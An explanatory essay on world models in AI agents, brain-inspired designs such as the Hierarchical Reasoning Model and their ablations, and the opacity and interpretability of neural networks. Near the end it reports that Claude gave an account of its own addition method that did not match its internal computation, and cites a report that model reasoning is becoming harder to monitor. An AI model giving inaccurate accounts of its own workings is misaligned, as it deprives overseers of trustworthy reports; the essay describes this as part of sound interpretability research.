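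In Marr's terms, the world-model theorem likewise constrains what a system must represent but leaves its method and physical parts open. The robot must have information equivalent to the figure 0.7, but it could store this in nerve cells, a transformer's weights or a printed table. A brain and a transformer that both did well enough in the same environment would have to agree roughly on its probabilities. They would agree only because both had learned about the same environment, so the theorem gives no reason to copy the brain.

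The proof also doesn't settle whether engineers should build in a world model, as Yann LeCun has proposed, or leave training to produce one. Richens and colleagues think it favours building one in, since an agent needs one. But the proof applies equally to a world model that emerges from training without anyone planning it.

They also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. This gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith, who doubt that anyone can model human surroundings. However, the theorem assumes that probabilities stay fixed, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that they do in human life. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the theorem doesn't apply there, so it can't show that a machine would fail.

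### Recovering a model without opening the system

The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works on a system whose weights are private, unlike methods that read a network's internals. Richens and colleagues suggest using it for safety. If an AI system becomes capable in a field that people can't model well, they could extract its model of that field and use it to check the system's plans.

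A tester can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether its model is correct. If a robot wrongly used a figure of 0.9 for the sticky door, it would first turn left at k = 9, and the tester would write down 0.9. Somebody would have to push the door to discover the error. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. Their method for certifying parts of an agent's model therefore starts from an independent measurement of the true probabilities.

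A wrong model can still be useful to an inspector, because an agent that consistently acts on it will make predictable mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure recovers an agent's model, whether or not it is true, if the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standard. The recovered model helps the inspector predict what the agent will do, but the inspector needs other evidence to know whether the agent will succeed.

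### What it means to contain a model

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to policies that only choose actions. In the theorem, an agent contains a world model if its choices are enough to determine one. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would qualify, even if nothing in it looked like a map or a forecast. The conference version of the theorem's paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is the safer word because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model.

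*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It requires the network's calculation to pass through a simplified version of the world's state. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn its camera image into a position on a floor plan, then use that position to control its motors. The paper also requires evidence that this simplified version isn't a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. The table of first actions would probably fail, since it has no intermediate step. But the paper's definition covers only the current state of the world, not the effects of actions, so it doesn't simply replace the theorem's definition.

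The theorem also depends heavily on the range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the behaviour of a perfect agent with a single goal reveals about its environment. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the amount of information is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions this is about 46 bits, but a full description of such an environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task with only a sketchy model of its environment.

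Harwood and colleagues also object that the theorem's goals are unnatural, and nobody does ask a robot for at most seven successful pushes. But this objection is stronger against specialized machines than general ones, because general intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks. A person who had used the door for a month could choose sensibly between the two options.

### Whether real systems meet the conditions

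A robot in a real building, or a language model dealing with customers, has too many possible states to list, so nobody can check its failure rate on every goal. A proof by Lu and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that real systems would pass. It shows that an imperfect agent that bases its actions only on its goal and the current state will exceed any failure limit below 1 once the goals are deep enough. Small faults roughly multiply, so an agent that did each step 99% as well as possible would do a 100-step task only about 37% as well as possible.

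This means that such agents never reach the unlimited accuracy that the formula seems to imply for very deep goals. The result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to goals up to a fixed depth. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents have world models in pieces, and that testers should certify one transition at a time. For small failure rates, this also gives a tighter guarantee. In one comparison at depth 100, their limit on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the original formula.

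A test of this used a maze with 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed certification. The same agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed.

Language models show a similar unevenness. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict the next state of a text-based environment can track its state over many steps, though their reliability depends on how much of the environment's behaviour the training covered and how complex the environment is. Because these models were trained specifically for this task, the result shows that a language model can contain a world model, but not that a language model trained for other purposes must contain one.

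An agent needs to learn even more to cope with changes in its surroundings. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. An agent can plan well using only that fact until somebody removes the light. Then it also needs to know whether the light triggers the alarm. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

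We can't tell from any of these results what an agent will try to do. In the door test, the tester supplies the goals, and a robot designed to keep people out could give the same answers as one designed to let them in. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan. Two agents with the same model could choose their actions by different methods, and they could behave very differently when nobody gives them goals.

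## Whether AI needs ingredients taken from the brain

In the door test, a person gave the robot its goals, whereas an animal's goals come largely from its own brain. Some researchers think the ability to generate goals is what AI most needs to borrow from neuroscience. Others would rather borrow the brain's ability to learn from little data, to keep learning throughout life, or to predict what an action will do. All of them can accept that a machine unlike a brain could be generally intelligent, but they claim that today's systems lack something brains have and that studying brains is a good way to find it. To meet Kokotajlo's standard, they would have to show that the missing feature is probably necessary and hard to obtain soon.

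Borrowing from the brain has worked before. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It stored moments of play and trained on them again later, much as the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays experiences. DeepMind later measured how much replay contributed by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system. Without replay, the program's score in Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

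Ten years later Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Adam Marblestone, called for AI to borrow much more from the brain. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one, such as an artificial beaver that can build a dam. They thought that reasoning and language rest on the skills people share with other animals, so AI researchers should aim for those skills first. Robots still fall well short of a beaver, but language models have since learned to draft contracts and help with mathematical research without passing any such test. Matching animals' skills remains a reasonable goal for robotics, but it no longer looks like a necessary first step towards cognitive ability.

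### Innate reward signals

Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. A language model's main signal, its error in predicting the next token, is simple. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many signals, which train different regions at different ages and together form a curriculum.

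He draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, produces little of use at birth and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and provides rewards. It rewards food, warmth, play and exploration rather than survival itself, because an animal can't learn from its own death. On this account, people learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

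This raises a puzzle about how genes can attach rewards to ideas that they couldn't anticipate. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer with the example of a spider:

1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a person. A crude visual system in the brainstem detects it, and the person flinches.
2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just beforehand.
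3. The cells that represent spiders turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to this part grow stronger.
4. Later somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the same cells, and the person feels alarm although nothing has scuttled anywhere.

Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Feeling ashamed in front of an admired colleague could arise in the same way, even though no gene contains the concept of a colleague.

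Some biological evidence fits this view. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where evolution would have had to put detailed instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to an older bird's song, and this signal goes quiet when the bird sings to a mate.

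These findings are good evidence that brains have many specialized teaching signals, but not that general intelligence depends on them. Marblestone calls his view a hunch. He also acknowledges that Byrnes's theory is incomplete both as biology and as an algorithm, so nobody can yet build the system and test it without the Thought Assessors.

Byrnes expects a generally intelligent machine to need something like curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. He doesn't expect it to need compassion or guilt, because some people seem to lack the usual social instincts and still understand the world very well. Leaving these drives out might therefore produce a capable machine with alarming goals, which is his main worry.

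Current methods already provide some of what Marblestone wants. Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models on collections of tasks, each with its own test of success, so people are writing a curriculum by hand. Human text may also partly substitute for curiosity, because the people who wrote it have already chosen what deserves attention. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of true general intelligence, and he may be right, but their progress so far shows that a simple main training signal, plus rewards that engineers choose, can produce a great deal of ability.

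### Learning from little data

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 130,000 times as much practice, counting only real roads. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner driver has already spent years seeing, moving about and guessing what other people will do. Waymo's total also includes all the miles driven so far, not just the minimum its system needed to learn to drive.

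When data are plentiful, a system that needs more of them is more expensive but no less able. Needing more data limits a system's ability when data are scarce, such as when it faces a new kind of problem with only three examples. General intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, so a generally intelligent system has to learn them from few examples, even if it needed many for its earlier learning.

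Language models need a great deal of training data, but once trained they can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. GPT-6 Astra also won most of the available points on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, even under the standard rules. A slow and wasteful training process can evidently produce a fairly quick learner, as evolution did.

The brain could still be a source of ideas for making training more efficient. Marblestone told Patel about the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas for vision systems with built-in assumptions, such as that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. A network that started with these assumptions would have less to learn from pictures. Marblestone also raised the possibility that the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model's basic training covers only predicting what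 comes next, so the model has to learn indirectly how to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence.

Patel asked why engineers couldn't just train a network to make all these predictions. Marblestone replied that this might be the way to do it, though others suspect that the brain uses a different learning algorithm. If Patel's suggestion works, engineers would borrow a training task from the brain and could keep the transformer.

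### Learning that continues after training

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI system can learn fully continuously. A person in a new job, by contrast, improves for months.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that a person can reason well without being able to form lasting memories. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. He still needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Many human tasks take weeks and depend on what happened earlier, so a system without lasting memory would fail at them.

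An AI system's memory doesn't have to work like the brain's. Text can store much of what a system needs to remember. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by keeping its earlier reasoning as text, without any change to its weights.

A model that relies on written notes probably can't store everything. In the 1970s, programmers tried to build a diagnostic system by asking doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turning their answers into hundreds of rules. As Transformer points out, this left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words. The model may have the same problem, because it can record that a client dislikes long emails more easily than it can record a feel for the client's moods. Resuming training could capture such knowledge in the weights, but only from time to time.

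Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, proposes a more brain-like solution. His network stores an association by switching on connections between units that are either active or silent, without gradually adjusting weights. He thinks the cerebellum and the cortex both work in a similar way. He has built small models of some cognitive functions, but a minimal general intelligence remains a goal. His work so far supports pursuing continuous learning, but does not show that continuous learning requires this design.

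### Built-in world models

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, doesn't expect larger language models alone to reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems around a world model. His proposed architecture, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every detail. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. A network that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity to predict the leaves. JEPA turns each frame into a shorter description and predicts the next description, which can omit the leaves and still include the ball's motion.

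Meta tested the idea with a version called V-JEPA 2. A robot using it followed commands to move particular objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants models that can predict the effects of actions much more generally, in office work as well as in the physical world. Transformer reports that this kind of planning currently works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

Of the proposed ingredients, the case for being necessary is strongest for a world model, because of the theorem of Richens and colleagues. But a world model that emerges from training would satisfy the theorem as well as a built-in one. Language models are often unreliable on long tasks, and people who favour built-in world models blame a poor grasp of cause and effect. They may be right, but small errors add up over a long task whatever causes them, so unreliability alone doesn't show that the architecture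 is at fault.

Resemblance to the brain is also a poor guide to where an idea came from. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Neuroscientists found only later that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Most of these proposals are too broad to test by removing one part at a time. Researchers have done this with a much smaller system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, far fewer than a large language model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the system as inspired by the brain.

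Wang and colleagues based the design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas, brain rhythms run at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain revise its first interpretation. HRM therefore has a slow module meant for planning and a fast module meant for detailed work. Both are ordinary transformer blocks, so the brain-inspired part is mainly how they are connected and trained.

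Each module has a state, which is a set of numbers that it keeps updating. If x is the puzzle, the updates are:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, x)
slow state ← S(slow state, fast state)

F and S are the calculations that the modules learn. In the main experiments, the fast module updates twice, then the slow module updates once. One pass runs this sequence twice, and the network's answer comes from the slow state.

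An outer refinement loop then repeats the whole process, starting each new pass from the states the last one left behind. There can be up to 16 passes, and the network learns to estimate when to stop. During training, the procedure compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. Counting every repetition, an input can go through the equivalent of 384 layers.

A method for finding square roots shows why repetition can help. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly averages the current guess with 2 divided by that guess to get the next one. The first four guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and the last is correct to four decimal places. The rule never changes, but each use starts from a better guess. HRM has to learn its rule from examples.

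HRM attracted most attention for its result on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's 2019 benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. In each task, the solver sees two or three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM's headline score was 41%, or 40.3% in the text of the paper, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size, making one direct prediction, scored 21%. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to HRM's hierarchical design and its ability to decide when to stop.

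Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity varies in. If the variation along three directions is 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is (1 + 1 + 1)² ÷ (1² + 1² + 1²) = 3. If it is 4, 1 and 1, the ratio falls to 2, because one direction dominates. After training, the ratio was about 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for its fast one. The mouse cortex shows a similar difference between higher and lower areas, but an untrained HRM does not. They say that this evidence is only correlational.

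### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32%, which was still impressive for such a small network. With only 100 tasks, chance alone could easily move a score by five points, and the hidden tasks may have been harder than the public ones. On the more difficult ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

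ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time. When its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of HRM's, although they hadn't tuned the transformer. HRM also used more computation, which may account for part of the gap. By contrast, adding a second pass of the refinement loop raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

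The loop mattered most during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time. The original comparison was therefore misleading, because the ordinary transformer that scored 21% lacked the loop as well as the two modules.

ARC Prize also found that HRM was less general than its score suggested. For each task, HRM received only the new grid and an identifying number, not the example grids. It had to have learned what that number meant during training, so it could not attempt a task whose number was missing from its training. The training program also turned its "1,000 training examples" into many more by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the tasks it would be tested on, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its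 ability came from training on those particular tasks.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and made the fast one twice as deep. The simpler network did about as well, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. If removing the slow module makes little difference to performance, the module's resemblance to the higher areas of a mouse's cortex doesn't explain why HRM solves puzzles.

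### A smaller network without the brain story

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the repetition but dropped the biological argument. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network for both kinds of update. Its two states are its current answer and its working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to update the answer, and then repeats both steps.

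| Percentage of puzzles solved | HRM | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Large mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The new network had about 7 million weights, or 5 million in the Sudoku version. That version used no attention and solved none of the mazes, so the best design depended on the task.

Jolicoeur-Martineau ran ablations on Sudoku to find out which choices mattered:

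| Version of the Tiny Recursive Model | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| HRM's shortcut for computing slopes | 56.5 |

The last row fits the brain-based explanation least well. HRM's training procedure computes slopes through only the final update of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed. For example, if a network multiplies its input x by the same weight w three times, its output is w³ × x, and the correct slope with respect to w is 3w² × x. The shortcut treats the result of the first two multiplications as fixed and gets w² × x, a third of the correct value. In a real network, the error can be larger for some slopes than for others, so the weights change in the wrong proportions.

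Wang and colleagues defended the shortcut partly because a brain is unlikely to store and retrace its whole history of activity. They also argued that it is a good approximation once the states stop changing from one update to the next. Jolicoeur-Martineau found little reason to think the states had stopped changing after so few updates. Tracing the slopes through a full round of updates raised the score from 56.5% to 87.4%, so the largest gain in the table came from making the method less like the brain.

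HRM was a real advance on hard puzzles, and its repeated feedback resembles something brains do. But the analogy to the brain was a poor guide to which parts of the design produced the gains, and only the ablations could identify them.

### What later studies found about fast and slow states

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could solve extremely hard Sudokus but fail one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept to a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to its training fixed this. On hard puzzles, its answers often stayed wrong for many passes and then suddenly became correct, which Ren and Liu think is more like guessing than reasoning. The error averaged across puzzles fell smoothly, but this would happen even if the error on each puzzle dropped suddenly, as long as the drops came at different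 times.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested whether the modules act as planner and worker. The slow state held most of the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast state carried the route in mazes. From the fourth pass onwards, replacing the fast state with one from another maze ruined about half of the valid paths, while doing the same to the slow state had little effect until the end. The roles Wang and colleagues assigned to the modules therefore don't hold across tasks.

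Rodrigues and Kang also found that good results on Sudoku required repeated refinement, but that a network with a single state did about as well as HRM. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules in networks of equal size. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules worked slightly better on Sudoku. The training method made a bigger difference. On arithmetic puzzles with answers outside the range seen in training, two ways of computing gradients through the same number of updates gave scores of 71.2% and 17.9%. Their best network, which had one shared module and 13.6 million weights, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

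The evidence from language points the other way. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) trained networks of about 1.2 billion weights to predict text. One network repeated a single block at a uniform speed. Its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among roughly 2,000 equally likely options. A network with fast and slow modules reduced this to about 65. But when Han gave all the networks the same training settings, an ordinary transformer with four layers did slightly better than the two-speed network. Han used only one dataset and one size of network, so the large gap between the one-speed and two-speed networks may not hold for other data or sizes. *Mela* (2026) raises the concern that the Tiny Recursive Model may not scale well, and brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience for that reason.

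Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They reviewed the evidence on both sides in November and built a network with a single state whose numbers change at different speeds. Each number follows the rule:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

A number with a = 1 copies the network's latest output, while a number with a = 0.1 moves only a tenth of the way toward it. If both start at 0 and the network outputs 10, then 0, then 10, the fast number becomes 10, 0 and 10 in turn, while the slow one becomes 1, 0.9 and 1.81. The network can use all of its numbers while it works, but its answer depends only on the slower half.

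This network solved 91.2% of the hard Sudokus at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for the Tiny Recursive Model in the same experiments. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50.0%, against the earlier model's published 44.6%. When Glass and colleagues made every number fast, the Sudoku score fell to 55.0%, even though the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles. The score was 81.9% when every number had the same intermediate speed, so mixing speeds added about nine points.

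Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help by making it harder for the network to memorize its training puzzles, and the gap between 99.3% and 55.0% supports this explanation. Engineers had tried networks with several speeds long before HRM, but a mixture of fast and slow activity was one of the ideas that Wang and colleagues took from the brain. An ablation undermined their account of a planner and a worker, but not this idea.

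## What it means for a system to be opaque, and how much of its insides can be read

A system can be hard to understand even when all of its insides can be read. Wang and colleagues could look up every weight in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but they still misjudged which parts of it solved the puzzles.

The best-known definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the relevant facts about it at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, because of the kind of creature he or she is.

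### Opaque to whom, and when

By this definition, a system can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or become clear to someone who studies it. The two-weight network described earlier is opaque to someone who has seen only its outputs, until they read the two weights and learn about the cut-off at zero.

A machine can also read some networks better than a person can. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes experiments that Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and collaborators published in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights that the network played the video game Pong. A human specialist would struggle to work this out. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model by changing its weights, and the model's score on a maths test rose sixfold. These networks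 were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training data included similar experiments by people. Even if machines learn to read much larger networks, people will still need a way to check the machines' findings.

Humphreys's definition doesn't specify which facts are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that a scientist can divide a climate simulation into a few large steps or a huge number of small ones. On the first division, the scientist can know the result of each step, so the simulation isn't opaque. Nobody could know every addition, but it isn't obvious that every addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid this problem by calling a computation opaque if people cannot check by hand that it is correct, however they divide it up.

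Beisbart thinks this is too narrow. Someone could be certain that a simulation had solved its equations correctly and still not know why it predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better, because researchers usually understand some of what a network does and want to understand more.

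### Secrecy, size and missing concepts

People can fail to understand an AI system for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* credits this point to Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 paper on machine learning distinguished between deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the difficulty of the algorithms themselves.

Secrecy is the easiest cause of opacity to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, but could publish them at any time. Several Chinese companies already publish their models' weights, but those models are still largely opaque.

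Size is a harder problem. Reading every weight in a 100-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. A standard transformer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so computing a single token by hand at one operation per second would take more than 6,000 years. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. If every step is relevant, large models are essentially opaque to human beings.

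But some very large systems can still be understood. A bottle of gas contains far more molecules than anyone could list, yet an engineer who knows the gas's pressure and the strength of the glass can predict whether the bottle will burst. This is possible because physicists found a few concepts, such as pressure, that summarize what all the molecules do.

Nobody has found such concepts for most of what a large network does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the exact mathematics of a trained network but don't know why it produces the behaviour they see.

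### Why a brain-like design would not help

A machine modelled on the brain might not be easier to understand, because people don't understand brains very well either. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) reports that many complex behaviours have resisted explanation in terms of mechanisms, and suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of "understanding".

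In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. This 1975 chip has about 3,500 transistors and powered the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it and reconstructed its wiring in software, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the cells of a human brain. The "behaviours" they studied were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

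They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A transistor is a switch, and one that stopped only Donkey Kong might contribute to some basic operation that the other two games did not use, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

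Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular sights. They found some, but this revealed little about what those transistors did. A statistical search for shared patterns of activity did better, picking out the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal. But none of the methods revealed the chip's organization, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form larger parts such as adders, and those parts carry out a program's instructions.

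The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Brains usually survive the loss of a single cell, and a scientist who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have designed an experiment to find it. The chip can also be understood, because anyone who knows about logic gates can follow its wiring. But the study shows that standard methods of analysis can fail even with perfect data when the investigator lacks the right concepts.

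The simulated cells in a whole brain emulation would also be hard to label. According to UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile*, researchers at Columbia University analysed recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex and found that most cells respond to more than one kind of information, such as an object's colour and shape. Copying the brain's method would make a machine easier to understand only if people already understood that method.

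### A small network that adds by trigonometry

Researchers have sometimes decoded a method that no person designed. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues decoded how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. This kind of addition works like adding hours on a clock that has 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead treats each number as an angle:

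1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. If the whole circle has 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.186 degrees, so 60 becomes 191.15° and 70 becomes 223.01°.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. For the cosine, this uses the rule cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B, which here gives 0.7174 − 0.1319 = 0.5855.
3. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, it computes the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The cosine is 1 if the two angles match, and lower otherwise.
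4. It chooses the answer with the highest score.

The combined angle is 414.16°, which is the same direction as 54.16°, or 17 steps. Going past the top of the circle therefore has the same effect as subtracting 113.

With only one circle, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 17. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart instead of one. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 18 scores about −2.

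Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by ablation. When they removed these five patterns from the network's activity, it could no longer add, but removing the other patterns of this kind did not make it worse at adding.

Understanding the method also explained a puzzle in the training. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For a long time it got those pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, then rather suddenly began to get the others right too. The researchers measured the trigonometric patterns directly and found that these had been growing steadily well before the test score improved, which could not be seen from the network's answers alone.

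The network was a favourable case, because it did a single task whose mathematics the researchers already knew well. Their explanation also doesn't cover every network that does modular addition. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 that transformers with a slightly different design can learn another method, in which the network averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. Two networks with nearly the same design can therefore give the same answers and still need separate explanations.

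### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model is much harder to decode because it uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. In March 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was then selling. Its researchers built a more readable imitation of part of the network, in which each unit tended to represent one concept. They then traced which units influenced which others in producing an answer.

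When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths. One estimated roughly how large the answer should be, and the other worked out only the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, for example, the two paths together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The unit that combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 was also active in texts that didn't look like sums. One was a reference to a journal article, where Claude could work out the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Claude had learned a piece of arithmetic it could use in many settings, which is evidence against it having merely memorized a list of sums.

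When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, written the 5, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers found no sign of this method in the calculation. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing addition during training. A system's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of what the method is. The text in which models work through a problem before answering is another source of evidence, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' reasoning is becoming less visible.

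Anthropic's researchers reported that their technique gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. The imitation may also have used a different method from the real network in some places. To test for this, they interfered with units in the real network to see whether its answers changed as expected, and in the published examples they mostly did.

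### Neurons that mix concepts

The researchers needed an imitation because the network's own neurons had seemed unreadable. In this field, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the small ordinary networks inside a transformer. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that neurons aren't natural units for people to study, since many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the most famous example, one neuron in an image network called InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

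The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning concepts to combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but a hundred form 4,950. But combinations can interfere with one another. A cat on a chair would activate all three neurons, and so would a cat eating bread. The scheme works well only if few concepts are active at once.

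If networks do this, a researcher can't tell from neuron 1 alone whether it is responding to a cat or a chair, because it is active for both. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe the first network's activity using as few "features" as possible at a time from a long list. When neurons 1 and 2 are active together, the autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron or a single feature for the pair. Training penalizes using more features, so if the pair occurs often enough, the autoencoder learns a feature for it, which a researcher can then label "cat".

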